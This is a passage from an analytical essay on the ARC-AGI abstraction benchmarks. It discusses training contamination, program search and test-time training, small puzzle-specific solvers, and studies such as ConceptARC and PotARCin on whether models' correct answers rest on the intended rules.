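This only works if developers finish the model before they see the new version. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly met that condition, since Anthropic released it a month before the full version 3, although ARC Prize had already published a few preview games. According to the survey, it scored 93.0% on version 1 and 68.8% on version 2. When version 3 launched, it scored 0.50%. That is weak transfer, even allowing for the harsher scoring and the memory problems described earlier. Once developers have had months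 to study the public games, a good score on version 3 is weaker evidence of transfer.

Researchers also have to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, which the 50 new puzzles did not do. They could give both the old and the new puzzles to ordinary people, and subtract the people's drop from the model's:

```
unexplained drop = (model's old score − model's new score)
                 − (people's old score − people's new score)
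```

If a model's score fell from 85% to 45% and people's fell from 80% to 65%, the harder puzzles would account for about 15 points of the model's drop, leaving 25 unexplained. The model might have lacked practice with the new puzzles, or they might have had some feature, such as larger grids, that is harder for models than for people. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by changing only the surface of a puzzle, such as its colours or the symbols that stand for them.

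The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model, including ARC-like puzzles in the training data of only one. Researchers would compare the copies on hidden ARC-AGI puzzles and on a task that looks different, such as learning an invented card game from a written transcript. If both copies did equally well on ARC-AGI, the practice puzzles would not explain the score. If the practised copy did better only on ARC-AGI, the gain would be specific to that kind of puzzle. If it also learned the card game faster, the practice would have taught it something more general. Outsiders can try this with small open models, but only the companies that train the leading models can do it with those, because only they can remove the puzzles from the training data.

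## Do test-time training and massive search count as abstraction?

Many of the best-known results on version 1 depended on what a system did during the test rather than on practice beforehand. Some systems tried thousands or millions of candidate rules until one fitted the examples, and others adjusted their own weights to each puzzle. If abstraction means finding what a few examples have in common and ignoring the rest, it is not obvious that either method involves much of it.

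### Searching for a program

The winner of the 2020 competition, who entered as icecuber, wrote a library of operations on coloured grids and a program that tried sequences of them. The program kept any sequence that turned every example input into its output and applied it to the test input, but it learned nothing from one puzzle to the next.

A program that solves the bar puzzle in the first section might have four steps: split the grid into objects, measure their heights, select the tallest, and colour it red. A library of 100 operations allows 100⁴, or 100 million, four-step programs. A computer that checks 10,000 programs a second could try them all in under three hours, but trying every eight-step program would take it about 32,000 years.

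This growth limited the method. The winner scored about 20%, and Chollet and colleagues report that the highest score by any single entry of this kind was 40%. All the 2020 entries combined could solve 49% of the private puzzles with relatively little computing. The method works only on coloured grids unless a programmer writes a new library.

There are ways to search less. Many partial programs produce identical grids (flipping a grid twice leaves it unchanged), so a solver can keep one and drop the others. It can also guess which operations are worth trying:

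```
every combination:                      100 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 100,000,000
10,000 two-step programs give only
1,000 different results:                    1,000 × 100 × 100 =  10,000,000
a guess keeps 10 operations per step:       10 × 10 × 10 × 10 =      10,000
```

The guess makes the search 10,000 times smaller, but it sometimes discards an operation the solver needs. If the ten operations kept at each step include the right one 90% of the time, the search still finds about 66% of the rules.

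Dropping duplicates requires no insight into the puzzle, but making a good guess might. A person who looks at the bar puzzle notices that only one bar's colour changes, and noticing this kind of thing is much of what people mean by abstraction. It lets her rule out every operation that moves, rotates or copies something without trying any of them, so she only has to work out what is special about that bar.

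But a guess can also be good for reasons that have little to do with abstraction. A table of the operations that puzzle designers have used most often would shrink the search without using the current examples. Guesses are better evidence of abstraction if they depend on those examples and remain good when the rule is unlike any the solver has encountered.

*How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) recommends combining neural networks with program search, an idea Chollet had suggested in 2019. The solver in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) is one attempt at this. It uses quick learned intuitions to guide a slower search for a program.

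In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had the language model GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples, and had the model debug the most promising ones. He announced a score of about 50% on public puzzles. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private one. When GPT-4o answered directly, in one attempt, it scored 9% and 5% on those sets.

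Greenblatt's method was expensive. The leaderboard allowed each entry up to $10,000 in model fees, about 1,000 times the computing budget of the main competition. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a score of 85% would take about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. They also noted that guided searches did not yet clearly beat brute force. However, GPT-4o was writing in a general programming language, where far more programs are possible, and nobody had given it a library of grid operations. The method can also be used for other problems that have examples to check a program against.

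Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program from 2026 that guides its search without a neural network. AlexNot uses evolutionary search, repeatedly varying its best programs and keeping the improvements. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge guide what it tries. It favours programs that compress the examples, meaning simple programs with few errors.

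AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of version 2, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a reported price of $0.000035 each. The third-place entry in the 2025 competition scored 12.64%, though on private puzzles. Combined with NVARC, which won with 24%, AlexNot reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, so it probably solves some puzzles that NVARC misses. A separate version rediscovers known differential equations in physics, biology and business from sparse, noisy measurements.

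### Learning during the test

A puzzle with three examples seems to offer far too little data for training a neural network. Test-time training gets more out of them. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, took a language model with 8 billion parameters that they had already trained on synthetic puzzles, and did the following for each test puzzle:

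1. They hid the output of one example, which turned the examples into a small practice puzzle with a known answer, and did the same with the others.
2. They flipped, rotated and recoloured these practice puzzles to produce up to 250 of them.
3. They briefly trained a small set of extra weights on the practice puzzles.
4. They had the adjusted model solve several flipped or rotated versions of the real puzzle, turned the answers back, and submitted the two most common.

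Each puzzle got its own set of extra weights. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, test-time training raised the model's score from 18.3% to 47.1%. Starting from another team's model, it scored 53.0%. Combined with a program-writing system, it scored about 62%, but this combination scored only 47.5% on the semi-private puzzles.

The ARChitects, who won the 2024 competition, also used test-time training and scored 53.5% on the private set. Their system had under 12 hours to attempt 100 puzzles on one graphics processor. ARC Prize put the cost of that much computing at about $10, or 10 cents a puzzle, not counting earlier training.

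In tests with a smaller model, leaving out the flips, rotations and colour changes reduced the number of solved puzzles by 55%. So some of the method's success comes from people building in the assumption that a rule usually still holds after such changes.

The adjusted weights are hard to interpret, but they may contain something like a rule. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) studies VARC, a network that treats the puzzles as images and represents each one by an embedding, a learned list of numbers. The paper presents a form of test-time training that learns an embedding for the new puzzle. On four sets of puzzles, these embeddings matched the underlying rules better than those from the usual method, which retrains the whole network. This is some evidence that learning during the test can capture what the examples have in common.

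Test-time training also helped on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 varied reasoning tasks. Without any preliminary training on synthetic tasks, Akyürek and colleagues used it to raise accuracy to 57.8%, from 50.5% with ten examples in the prompt. The gains were largest on tasks such as matching brackets and putting adjectives in the right order, but accuracy fell on evaluating logical expressions, which requires step-by-step calculation.

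### Networks trained only on puzzles

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network with only 7 million parameters that was never trained on ordinary text. TRM starts with a draft answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this process up to 16 times. It scored 44.6% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on those of ARC-AGI-2. Training took about three days on four high-end graphics processors.

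TRM learns an embedding for every puzzle and for each of about 1,000 altered copies of it, so a new puzzle requires more training. It therefore trains on the examples in the test puzzles as well as on the training puzzles, without seeing the test answers.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde reports matching TRM's score with a small standard transformer and no recursion. Training and testing together took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Vakde also objects to calling TRM a 7-million-parameter model, because its embeddings add more than 100 million trained parameters.

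Both systems learn from many puzzles at once, so their scores don't show how much they can learn from a single puzzle. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) tested this by training TRM and VARC on each test puzzle separately, with and without earlier training on other puzzles. Vakde ran a similar test. The table also includes CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters that is trained from scratch on each puzzle, which takes about 20 minutes per puzzle.

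| System | With training on other puzzles | With one puzzle's examples alone |
|---|---|---|
| TRM, in the separate-puzzle test | 37.5% | 19.6% |
| Vakde's transformer | 44% | 20% |
| VARC | 40.0% | 35.5% |
| CompressARC | not applicable | 20% |

TRM and Vakde's transformer lose about half their score without the other puzzles, so both bring much of what they need to a new puzzle instead of working it out on the spot. VARC loses much less, perhaps because its design already treats a grid as an image. The figures for TRM and VARC come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

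### Is trying many possibilities a form of intelligence?

Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud of Lab42, the Swiss institute that ran two of the early ARC competitions, think that massive trial and error cannot be a basis for AGI. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they define a more intelligent agent as one that more efficiently achieves diverse goals in diverse worlds with little knowledge. They argue that ARC-AGI puzzles have two features that let a system succeed without much of this ability.

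One feature is that every rule in the puzzles combines basic operations from a small, finite set, so a solver only has to find the right combination. In most real problems, the harder part is working out which aspects matter and how they relate. The other feature is that a solver can check any number of candidate rules against the examples before submitting an answer. By contrast, someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink. A robot could rehearse in a simulation, but only if somebody already knew enough about the situation to build one.

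Pfister and Jud applied this argument to OpenAI's o3, whose best run cost an estimated $346,000, and concluded that its score came from knowledge and computing power, not intelligence. They relied on Chollet's description of o3's method as a search through possible programs.

Their argument is a convincing reason not to infer general intelligence from a high score on the grid puzzles, but a less convincing reason to deny that search involves any intelligence. They define intelligence as a matter of degree, so a system that finds the right rule inefficiently should count as somewhat intelligent. They also point out that some puzzles require notions missing from Chollet's list, such as logical "and" and "or", which makes it harder to maintain that the designers give every solver a complete set of operations.

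Version 3 partly meets their objection, because every move in a game counts against the score. A model can still search without making moves, but it must first learn how the game works. Pfister and Jud want to go much further, with a benchmark in which a system would never face the same world twice. It might have to build housing on a simulated Mars or produce a chemical element in a universe with four spatial dimensions.

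Chollet's objection is about inefficiency. He and his colleagues argued in 2024 that any search can score higher with more computing, so a score reflects both the method and its computing budget. In experiments by Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, for example, giving TRM about 20 times as much training on each test puzzle raised its score by a median of 5.4 points, but increased the computing time for 400 puzzles from roughly 10–14 hours to about 150. For this reason, ARC Prize plots each score against its cost on the *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard*, where it states that true intelligence includes solving problems with minimal resources.

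One defence of search is that people do it too. A person who spends five minutes on a puzzle has usually thought of several rules and rejected most of them. Case and Danger treat search as one of three basic principles of thought. They agree with Chollet, though, that it has to be efficient, since blind trial and error would solve anything given unlimited resources. Vahdati and colleagues take "refinement is intelligence" as a central theme of the 2025 competition, by which they mean that good solvers propose an answer, check it and improve it.

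Another view is that only results matter, as in Turing's imitation game, where an interrogator judges a machine by its answers. This is reasonable for someone who just wants the puzzle solved, but it doesn't help predict how a system will do on other tasks. If a language model and a program that applies grid operations both score 40%, only the language model is likely to help with a spreadsheet.

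### Comparing the methods

The dispute suggests comparing the methods on how efficiently they find the answer, whether they work on other problems, and where their operations come from. Their ranking depends on which of these criteria is used.

| Method | Reported cost | Use beyond ARC puzzles | Source of the operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search, 2020 | Relatively little computing | None without a new library | A programmer wrote them |
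| Greenblatt's program sampling | Up to $10,000 per entry | Problems with examples to check against | Python, with guesses from GPT-4o's training |
| Test-time training, 2024 winners | About 10 cents a puzzle, plus earlier training | A similar method helped on language tasks | Learned from text and many ARC-like puzzles |
| TRM | About three days on four processors | Sudoku and mazes, after separate training | Learned from puzzles, with human-designed variations |
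| Vakde's transformer | 67 cents for the whole test | None reported | Learned from puzzles, with human-designed variations |
| AlexNot | $0.000035 a puzzle | Differential equations, in a separate version | People wrote the pattern-matchers |

The specialists are much cheaper. Vakde's small transformer cost 67 cents for 400 puzzles, or about a sixth of a cent each. If low cost showed abstraction, the transformer would be far better at abstraction than GPT-4o with Greenblatt's program sampling.

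But Chollet defines intelligence in terms of experience and prior knowledge, not money. In the version of TRM that Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck tested, the standard settings show the network each of a puzzle's three examples in 1,001 variations, 100 times over. That makes about 300,000 presentations for one puzzle, after 130 million in earlier training, whereas a person sees only the three examples. TRM is cheap to run but needs a lot of experience to learn. The brute-force program needs hardly any experience because its author supplied the knowledge.

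Better hardware also lowers prices without making the search any less blind. A better measure would be the fraction of possible candidates that a solver considers. Blind search can find short rules quickly but not long ones, so quick success on long rules suggests that something is guiding the search. Even this measure can mislead, because a system may keep searching longer than it needs to. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that on one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and its Deep Think mode used 138,000.

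The methods differ more clearly in how well they transfer to other tasks, provided one distinguishes a method from a trained system. TRM's design works on several kinds of puzzle, scoring 87.4% on very hard Sudokus and 85.3% on large mazes. But these scores came from separately trained networks, and the variant that did best at Sudoku scored 0% on the mazes. The network that solves ARC puzzles can't solve Sudokus. Test-time training transfers better, because one language model can adapt to many tasks from a few examples of each.

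Even within ARC-AGI, the small networks transfer poorly. TRM's score falls from 44.6% on version 1 to 7.8% on version 2, and Vakde's from 44% to 7%. Both lose more than four-fifths of their score, while Vahdati and colleagues report that methods of all kinds typically lose between half and two-thirds. This suggests that the small networks have learned to handle short rules but cannot combine them into long ones.

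The source of the operations is the hardest criterion to apply, because every solver starts with some. People inherit some core notions and learn others as children. Vakde's transformer learned its operations, but it depended on a grid position encoding suited to ARC puzzles. Replacing it with a simpler one reduced the score to 24%.

It may be fairer to ask whether a system can make new operations when the old ones don't fit. The 2020 program could not. Eric Pang's entry in the 2025 competition came closer. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, it built a library of reusable program parts as it worked and used them to guide later searches. If a system stored "select the tallest object" after it helped solve one puzzle, then used it in a different kind of puzzle, that would be good evidence that the system had formed an abstraction.

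By these criteria, test-time training and guided program search can involve some abstraction, but brute-force search over a hand-written library involves very little. Most of the abstraction in the 2020 program came from the person who wrote it.

### What the small solvers imply

Vakde's transformer can only solve ARC puzzles, yet it scores 44% on version 1, so that score does not require general intelligence. The combined 2020 entries had already suggested this.

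The small solvers do not show that a narrow system could solve nearly everything. Vakde found that several runs of the model together solved 55% of the puzzles, and expects that a similar design could reach 65%. The best commercial models reach 98.5%. No solver of this size has come close to solving version 2, whose designers tried to exclude puzzles that brute force could solve. AlexNot's 13.33% shows that symbolic search can still solve some of version 2, but it left most of the test unsolved.

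The last few puzzles may require abilities that the first half do not, or they may only require more of the same, such as longer searches, better guesses and more practice. The small solvers cannot settle this, but they do show that some points in an ARC-AGI score are stronger evidence than others. On version 1, a rise from 0% to 45% is almost no evidence of general intelligence, because a 67-cent specialist can achieve it. A rise from 65% to 95% is stronger evidence, at least until someone builds a specialist that can do the same.

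## Does a correct answer mean the model found the intended rule?

A correct grid does not reveal which rule the solver used, as the bar puzzle in the first section showed. A solver can even get full credit for a rule that works only by coincidence.

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, the score someone achieves, from competence, the ability the score is supposed to reveal. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. A student can perform well by cheating, or know the material but perform badly because of panic. They argue that researchers tend to doubt language models' successes but take their failures at face value. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) names two opposite errors, anthropomorphism (reading human traits into a model too easily)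 and anthropodenial (the primatologist Frans de Waal's word for dismissing an ability because it doesn't look human).

### Asking models for the rule

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, revised 2026), a study by researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, looked for both errors. It used ConceptARC, which has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and three test grids per puzzle, for 480 tests in all. ConceptARC's designers meant the puzzles to be easy for people.

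The researchers gave every test to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one attempt and had to return both the output grid and the rule in words. The researchers presented the grids as either numbers or images, and tested the models both with and without Python.

The team then sorted the rules into three classes. Intended rules used the concept the designers had in mind, unintended rules fitted all the examples but relied on some other pattern, and wrong rules did not fit the examples. To check how consistent the sorting was, four annotators independently classified 192 rules. On average, two annotators agreed on 84.8% of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.70, which means that agreement was 70% of the way from the level expected by chance, about half the rules, to full agreement. The labels are good enough to compare large groups of rules, but any single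 label is open to dispute.

For comparison, the researchers used unpublished data from an earlier experiment in which people recruited online solved the same tests from images. That experiment collected written rules only for correct answers.

A model may not have used the rule it states to solve the puzzle, since it could produce the grid another way and make up the explanation afterwards. But in more than 90% of the cases the team examined, the grid followed from the stated rule, even when the grid was wrong. This makes invented explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

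### Removing the top and bottom objects

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the highest and lowest of several coloured objects on a grid. One person wrote that you remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude's rule was essentially the same.

Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by number of cells, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fits every example by coincidence, so the team classed it as unintended. It produced the wrong test grid. o3 proposed deleting every object of the smallest size, which did not fit all the examples.

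Colour numbers in ARC-AGI are arbitrary labels, like the numbers on football shirts, but a model that reads the grids as text can still sort by them. Here is an invented puzzle in which the solver must keep the middle colour of a row:

```
example 1:   2 5 8  →  5
example 2:   1 4 6  →  4

test A:      3 7 9  →  7 by position, 7 by number
test B:      7 2 9  →  2 by position, 7 by number
```

A model that keeps the middle-sized number gets full marks if the designer happens to choose test A. Claude got the correct grid in a similar way on a real puzzle about the middle colour. It listed the colours that appeared least often, sorted them by number and returned the second smallest.

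Other shortcuts didn't involve the numbers. To find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping ones, Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. On another puzzle, o3 correctly narrowed the answer to a line at the top or on the right. Its rule for choosing between them wasn't the intended one, but would still be right about half the time. *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, an earlier poster by Beger, Fu and colleagues, shows a correct grid from o3 alongside a rule that fails on two of the puzzle's examples.

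### How often the right answer came from the wrong rule

o3 did best on text without Python, with 77.1% of grids correct, against 73% for people. The main analysis of the rules uses the runs with Python:

| Model | Correct grids, text | Share of those with unintended or wrong rules | Correct grids, images | Intended rule stated, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 28% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
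| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

About 7% of people's correct answers came with unintended or wrong rules. For o3, the share was about 32% when it ran without Python and scored 77.1%. The share was lower with Python, so Python did not cause o3's shortcuts.

o3 gave both a correct grid and the intended rule on about 55% of the tests. People did so on at least 54%, or about 66% if the rules the team could not classify were like the rest. o3 had a small lead on correct grids alone, but it probably trails people when the intended rule is also required.

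The gap between o3's 27% and the human 7% is less certain than it looks, because the human data is incomplete. For 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear for the team to classify. If all of those answers had relied on shortcuts, which is unlikely, the human share would be 26%.

Individual answers also varied a lot between runs. When the team ran 48 tests three times, each model's overall rates stayed stable, but the rule it stated fell into the same class all three times on only 54% to 56% of the tests. o3 could often find the intended rule, though not every time. Across its text settings, it stated that rule at least once on 86% of the 480 tests.

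On images, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. When o3 was given images instead of text, the share of its grids that were correct fell from 75.6% to 29.2%, but the share of its rules that were the intended ones fell only from about 57% to 40%. In roughly half the cases where it stated the intended rule from an image, it produced the wrong grid. Many of these errors were perceptual, such as misjudging the size of the grid or putting an object slightly out of place. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore underestimate their humanlike reasoning on images (anthropodenial) and overestimate it on text (anthropomorphism).

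People more often described the rules in terms of objects and shapes, while the models more often described them in terms of cells, rows and values. The researchers take this as a sign that models rely less on the notion of an object. But the people saw pictures and the models read tables of numbers, so some of the difference may come from the format.

### Replacing the numbers with symbols

If models exploit the numbers that stand for colours, their scores should fall when those numbers are replaced. The team tested this in a small experiment on ARC-AGI itself, swapping each digit for a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, and giving GPT-5.2 the public evaluation puzzles twice in each form.

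| Puzzles | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

When the same puzzles were encoded differently, GPT-5.2's score fell by an average of about 14 points on ARC version 1 and 8 points on version 2, roughly a third of its version 2 score. A person looking at coloured squares would not have noticed any difference. The researchers conclude that the model has overfitted to the usual encoding through training on ARC puzzles.

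That explanation is plausible, but symbols may also be harder to process for reasons unrelated to ARC. A similar dispute arose over letter puzzles, in which a solver sees ABC change to ABE and must change MNO the same way. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, models did much worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One group concluded that the models could not reason by analogy in general, while another replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which models do badly without tools.

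Shuffling the digits, so that red becomes 7 and grey becomes 1, would be a better test. The text would look as familiar as before, but the model could no longer rely on a memorised colour code or a coincidental order. GPT-5.2 still solved about 65% of the version 1 puzzles in the symbol test, so it kept most of its ability.

### Is an unintended rule a failure of intelligence?

More than one rule will always fit a few examples, so a solver that finds an unintended one has arguably done what the puzzle required. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to treat any departure from human strategy as a sign that a solution lacks generality. A model that learned a general method of addition that no person uses would still be competent at addition, unlike a model that had memorised a huge table of sums and could not add numbers missing from it.

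Some of the rules the Santa Fe team lists as unintended do fairly well by this standard. In an "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini recoloured magenta cells that touched a black area reaching the edge of the grid. A programmer might define "outside" in much the same way, and the rule works for enclosures of any shape, though it could miss cells in the middle of a large object. Rules based on colour numbers do much worse, because they give different answers if someone renumbers the colours.

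The researchers reply that they do not call unintended rules incorrect, only different from the rules the designers intended. They accept that unfamiliar ways of reasoning can be valuable, for example in finding patterns in protein data. They question the assumption that a high ARC score shows the humanlike abstraction the benchmark was built to measure. They add that people will find it easier to work with AI systems that share human concepts and can explain themselves in those terms.

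People might take the same shortcuts if they had to work from tables of numbers. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested this, but they point out that claims about the models' humanlike reasoning are based on scores from the same number format.

This reply is a good objection to inferring humanlike abstraction from the score. But for general intelligence of any kind, it matters more whether the unintended rules work on new cases, and often they did not. The study's figures imply that o3's text grids were correct about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% when it stated an unintended one. Gemini's figures were almost the same.

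The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because only predictions that match the intended rule are scored as correct. But the choice of rule is not arbitrary, since ARC puzzles rely on solvers preferring a simple combination of basic notions to a complicated one that fits equally well. "Remove the top and bottom objects" is simpler than a list sorted by size and then by colour number, so a good learner should guess that it is more likely to hold next time.

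### Five uses of one rule

Another way to test competence is to see what a model can do with a rule, regardless of how it describes the rule. Beger and colleagues did this in September 2026 with PotARCin. The name alludes to "Potemkin understanding", in which a model answers benchmark questions correctly but fails closely related ones that a person who understood the concept would get right.

PotARCin uses the 400 public training puzzles of version 1 and asks for five things besides the ordinary answer. In the bar puzzle, they would be:

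| Use | What the model has to do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a Python program that turns the tallest bar red | It works on the original examples and about 300 others |
| Classification | Decide which of five pairs of grids follow the rule | All five decisions are right |
| Generation | Invent a new input and its output | The pair follows the rule |
| Editing | Repair a pair in which, say, the wrong bar is red | The new pair follows the rule and stays fairly close to the old one |
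| Inversion | Work out an input that would lead to a given output | Applying the rule to it gives that output |

Each request starts a new conversation, so the model cannot see its earlier answers. A puzzle counts as fully passed only if the model succeeds at all five uses. The researchers also tested P-ARC, the 50 hand-made puzzles described in the section on preparation.

| Model | Ordinary answers, version 1 | All five uses, version 1 | Expected if the five were independent | All five uses, new puzzles |
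|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 2% |

Kimi had the lowest ordinary score on version 1, 24 points below Claude, but did about as well as Claude on all five uses. A ranking by correct grids can therefore differ considerably from a ranking by what models can do with the rules.

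### How much of the drop is arithmetic?

Part of the fall from 84–89% to 38–58% for the three proprietary models follows from requiring five successes in a row. A solver that passes each use 90% of the time, with independent results, passes all five only 59% of the time:

```
0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59
```

The independence baseline in the table does the same calculation with each model's actual pass rates. For GPT-5.4 it is:

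```
definition × classification × generation × editing × inversion
  0.736    ×     0.838      ×   0.772    ×  0.840  ×   0.851   = 0.34
```

GPT-5.4 actually passed all five on 46.6% of the puzzles. Every model beat its baseline, by 7 to 19 points on version 1, as we would expect if some puzzles are easy in every format and others are hard in every format. If GPT-5.4 had failed the same puzzles each time, it would have passed all five on 73.6%, its rate for the hardest use. Its result lies between its baseline and that figure, so many of its failures were on puzzles whose rules it could use in other ways.

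Scattered failures might just be random slips. To check, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five uses and retested it in two ways, each with five questions. Asking for each of the five uses once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while asking for a typical single use five times did so in 20.2%. So most of the failures would have appeared through repetition alone. The difference is statistically significant, but when the researchers left out generation, the rates were nearly equal, at 15.0% and 14.4%. These results are fairly weak evidence that a model can use a rule in one way and not in another, and better evidence that one success overstates how reliably the model can use the rule.

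A second experiment on the same 20 puzzles supports that reading. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 ten new sets of questions about each puzzle, and it failed at least one set on 15 of the 20. All the failures were in answers it gave without a program, while its programs made no errors even on thousands of extra grids.

### Contradicting a correct program

The definition task produces a program, so the researchers could check whether a model's other answers agreed with it. They included only programs that passed the puzzle's own examples and test. On version 1, the program agreed with the model's other answer 99.1% of the time when that answer was right, but only 21.1% when it was wrong. On the new puzzles, the figures were 94.0% and 17.1%. The researchers conclude that a model's answers often contradict a rule it has defined correctly.

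The low figures are less surprising than they seem, because a correct program and a wrong answer have to disagree. Where the two did agree, the program was usually wrong about that grid too.

It is more informative to ask how often a model with a correct program went wrong elsewhere. Pooling the five models' counts gives these error rates:

| Use | Version 1 puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, per pair of grids | 7% | 19% |
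| Generation | 16% | 40% |
| Inversion | 10% | 30% |

When a model could write the right program for a familiar puzzle, it usually applied the rule correctly in other tasks too. It did so much less reliably for new puzzles, though the generation and inversion figures for those puzzles are based on fewer than 130 cases each.

Finding the rule in the first place was a bigger problem on the new puzzles. The share of programs that were correct ranged from 6% for MiniMax to 25% for Claude, and most failed programs ran normally but implemented the wrong rule. The models also often missed plausible mistakes, accepting between 47% and 71% of the wrong answers that members of the research team had made or designed.

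### The missing human comparison

Nobody has given PotARCin to a comparable group of people. The researchers reasonably say that a person who has learned a rule should be able to use it in all five ways, but people make mistakes too. In the collection of human attempts that PotARCin uses for its classification task, 374 of the 400 version 1 training puzzles have at least one wrong human answer.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls the bias behind such comparisons "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging machines against an inflated idea of human competence. A person who got each use right 90% of the time could get all five right only about 59% of the time, nearly the same as Gemini. Results on the new puzzles are much lower, but without a human score it is impossible to tell how much of that is due to the puzzles' difficulty.

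The models would probably also have scored higher with more reasoning, though by an unknown amount. The researchers generally used low reasoning effort because testing five uses multiplies the cost. When they gave Claude no thinking budget, its score on all five fell from 37.6% to 21.8%.

### Do newer models still take shortcuts?

The three models in the first study date from 2025, and far stronger ones have since appeared. In the closest follow-up, *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, but only ones with public weights. They generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten test inputs. They counted how many of the ten inputs a model got right, since a coincidental rule is unlikely to work on all ten, and did not classify the rules that models stated.

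The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one input right on 93% of the puzzles but all ten inputs right on only 23%. Faulty puzzles are unlikely to explain the gap, because at least one of the models solved all ten inputs on 69% of the puzzles. Some failures may be mistakes in drawing the grid, so the model may have found the right rule on some puzzles where it missed an input. But a benchmark with one test input per puzzle would have missed most of this inconsistency.

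The researchers also compared the internal states that different puzzles produced in Qwen. Puzzles requiring the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, tended to produce similar states. A puzzle's state was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Similar-looking grids explained only part of this. Puzzles that shared a concept, such as "inside and outside", were less clearly grouped, at 64.5%.

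This suggests that the model represents something more abstract than colours and positions, though not quite the concepts the designers intended. Mondorf and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the model uses these representations to solve the puzzles.

Another of their experiments suggests that shortcuts come partly from having too few examples. When they trained VARC, one of the small networks in the previous section, on three examples of each puzzle, it solved all ten inputs on 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so on 58%. With more examples, fewer rules fit by coincidence, but a system that needs 24 is a less efficient learner by Chollet's measure.

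A grid puzzle usually ends after one or two test inputs, so a wrong rule only has to work once or twice. Extra test inputs would expose shortcuts without giving the solver more help. The games in version 3 do this to some extent. In one game, the second level exposed Claude Opus 4.7's mistaken theory about teleporting.

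## Does abstraction ability come from scale and reasoning training?

In mid-2024, OpenAI's best model solved about one in twenty of version 1's hidden puzzles. Two years later, the leading models solved nearly all of them. If larger models and more training in reasoning produced this change, the scores are fair evidence of growing general intelligence, because the ability behind them should be useful for many other tasks. The scores are much weaker evidence if companies raised them by training models on similar puzzles.

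People were arguing about this before the scores rose, so their predictions can be compared with what happened.

### The argument for scale

One argument starts from a thought experiment in which a programmer writes a solver for ARC-AGI using methods Chollet would approve of, such as core knowledge and guided search. Researchers have designed a small programming language, RASP, for describing computations that a transformer can carry out. If someone could translate the solver into a transformer's weights, a transformer could solve the puzzles. Anyone who still thinks transformers can't learn to solve them would have to give a reason, such as that training would never find those weights, that nobody could collect the right data, or that the training would take more energy than the world can produce.

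The existence of transformer weights that could solve abstraction puzzles doesn't show that training will find them, just as weights could exist that store a huge table of puzzles and answers. A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so a long search may not fit into a single immediate answer. The search fits more easily if the model can write out intermediate steps, as reasoning models do.

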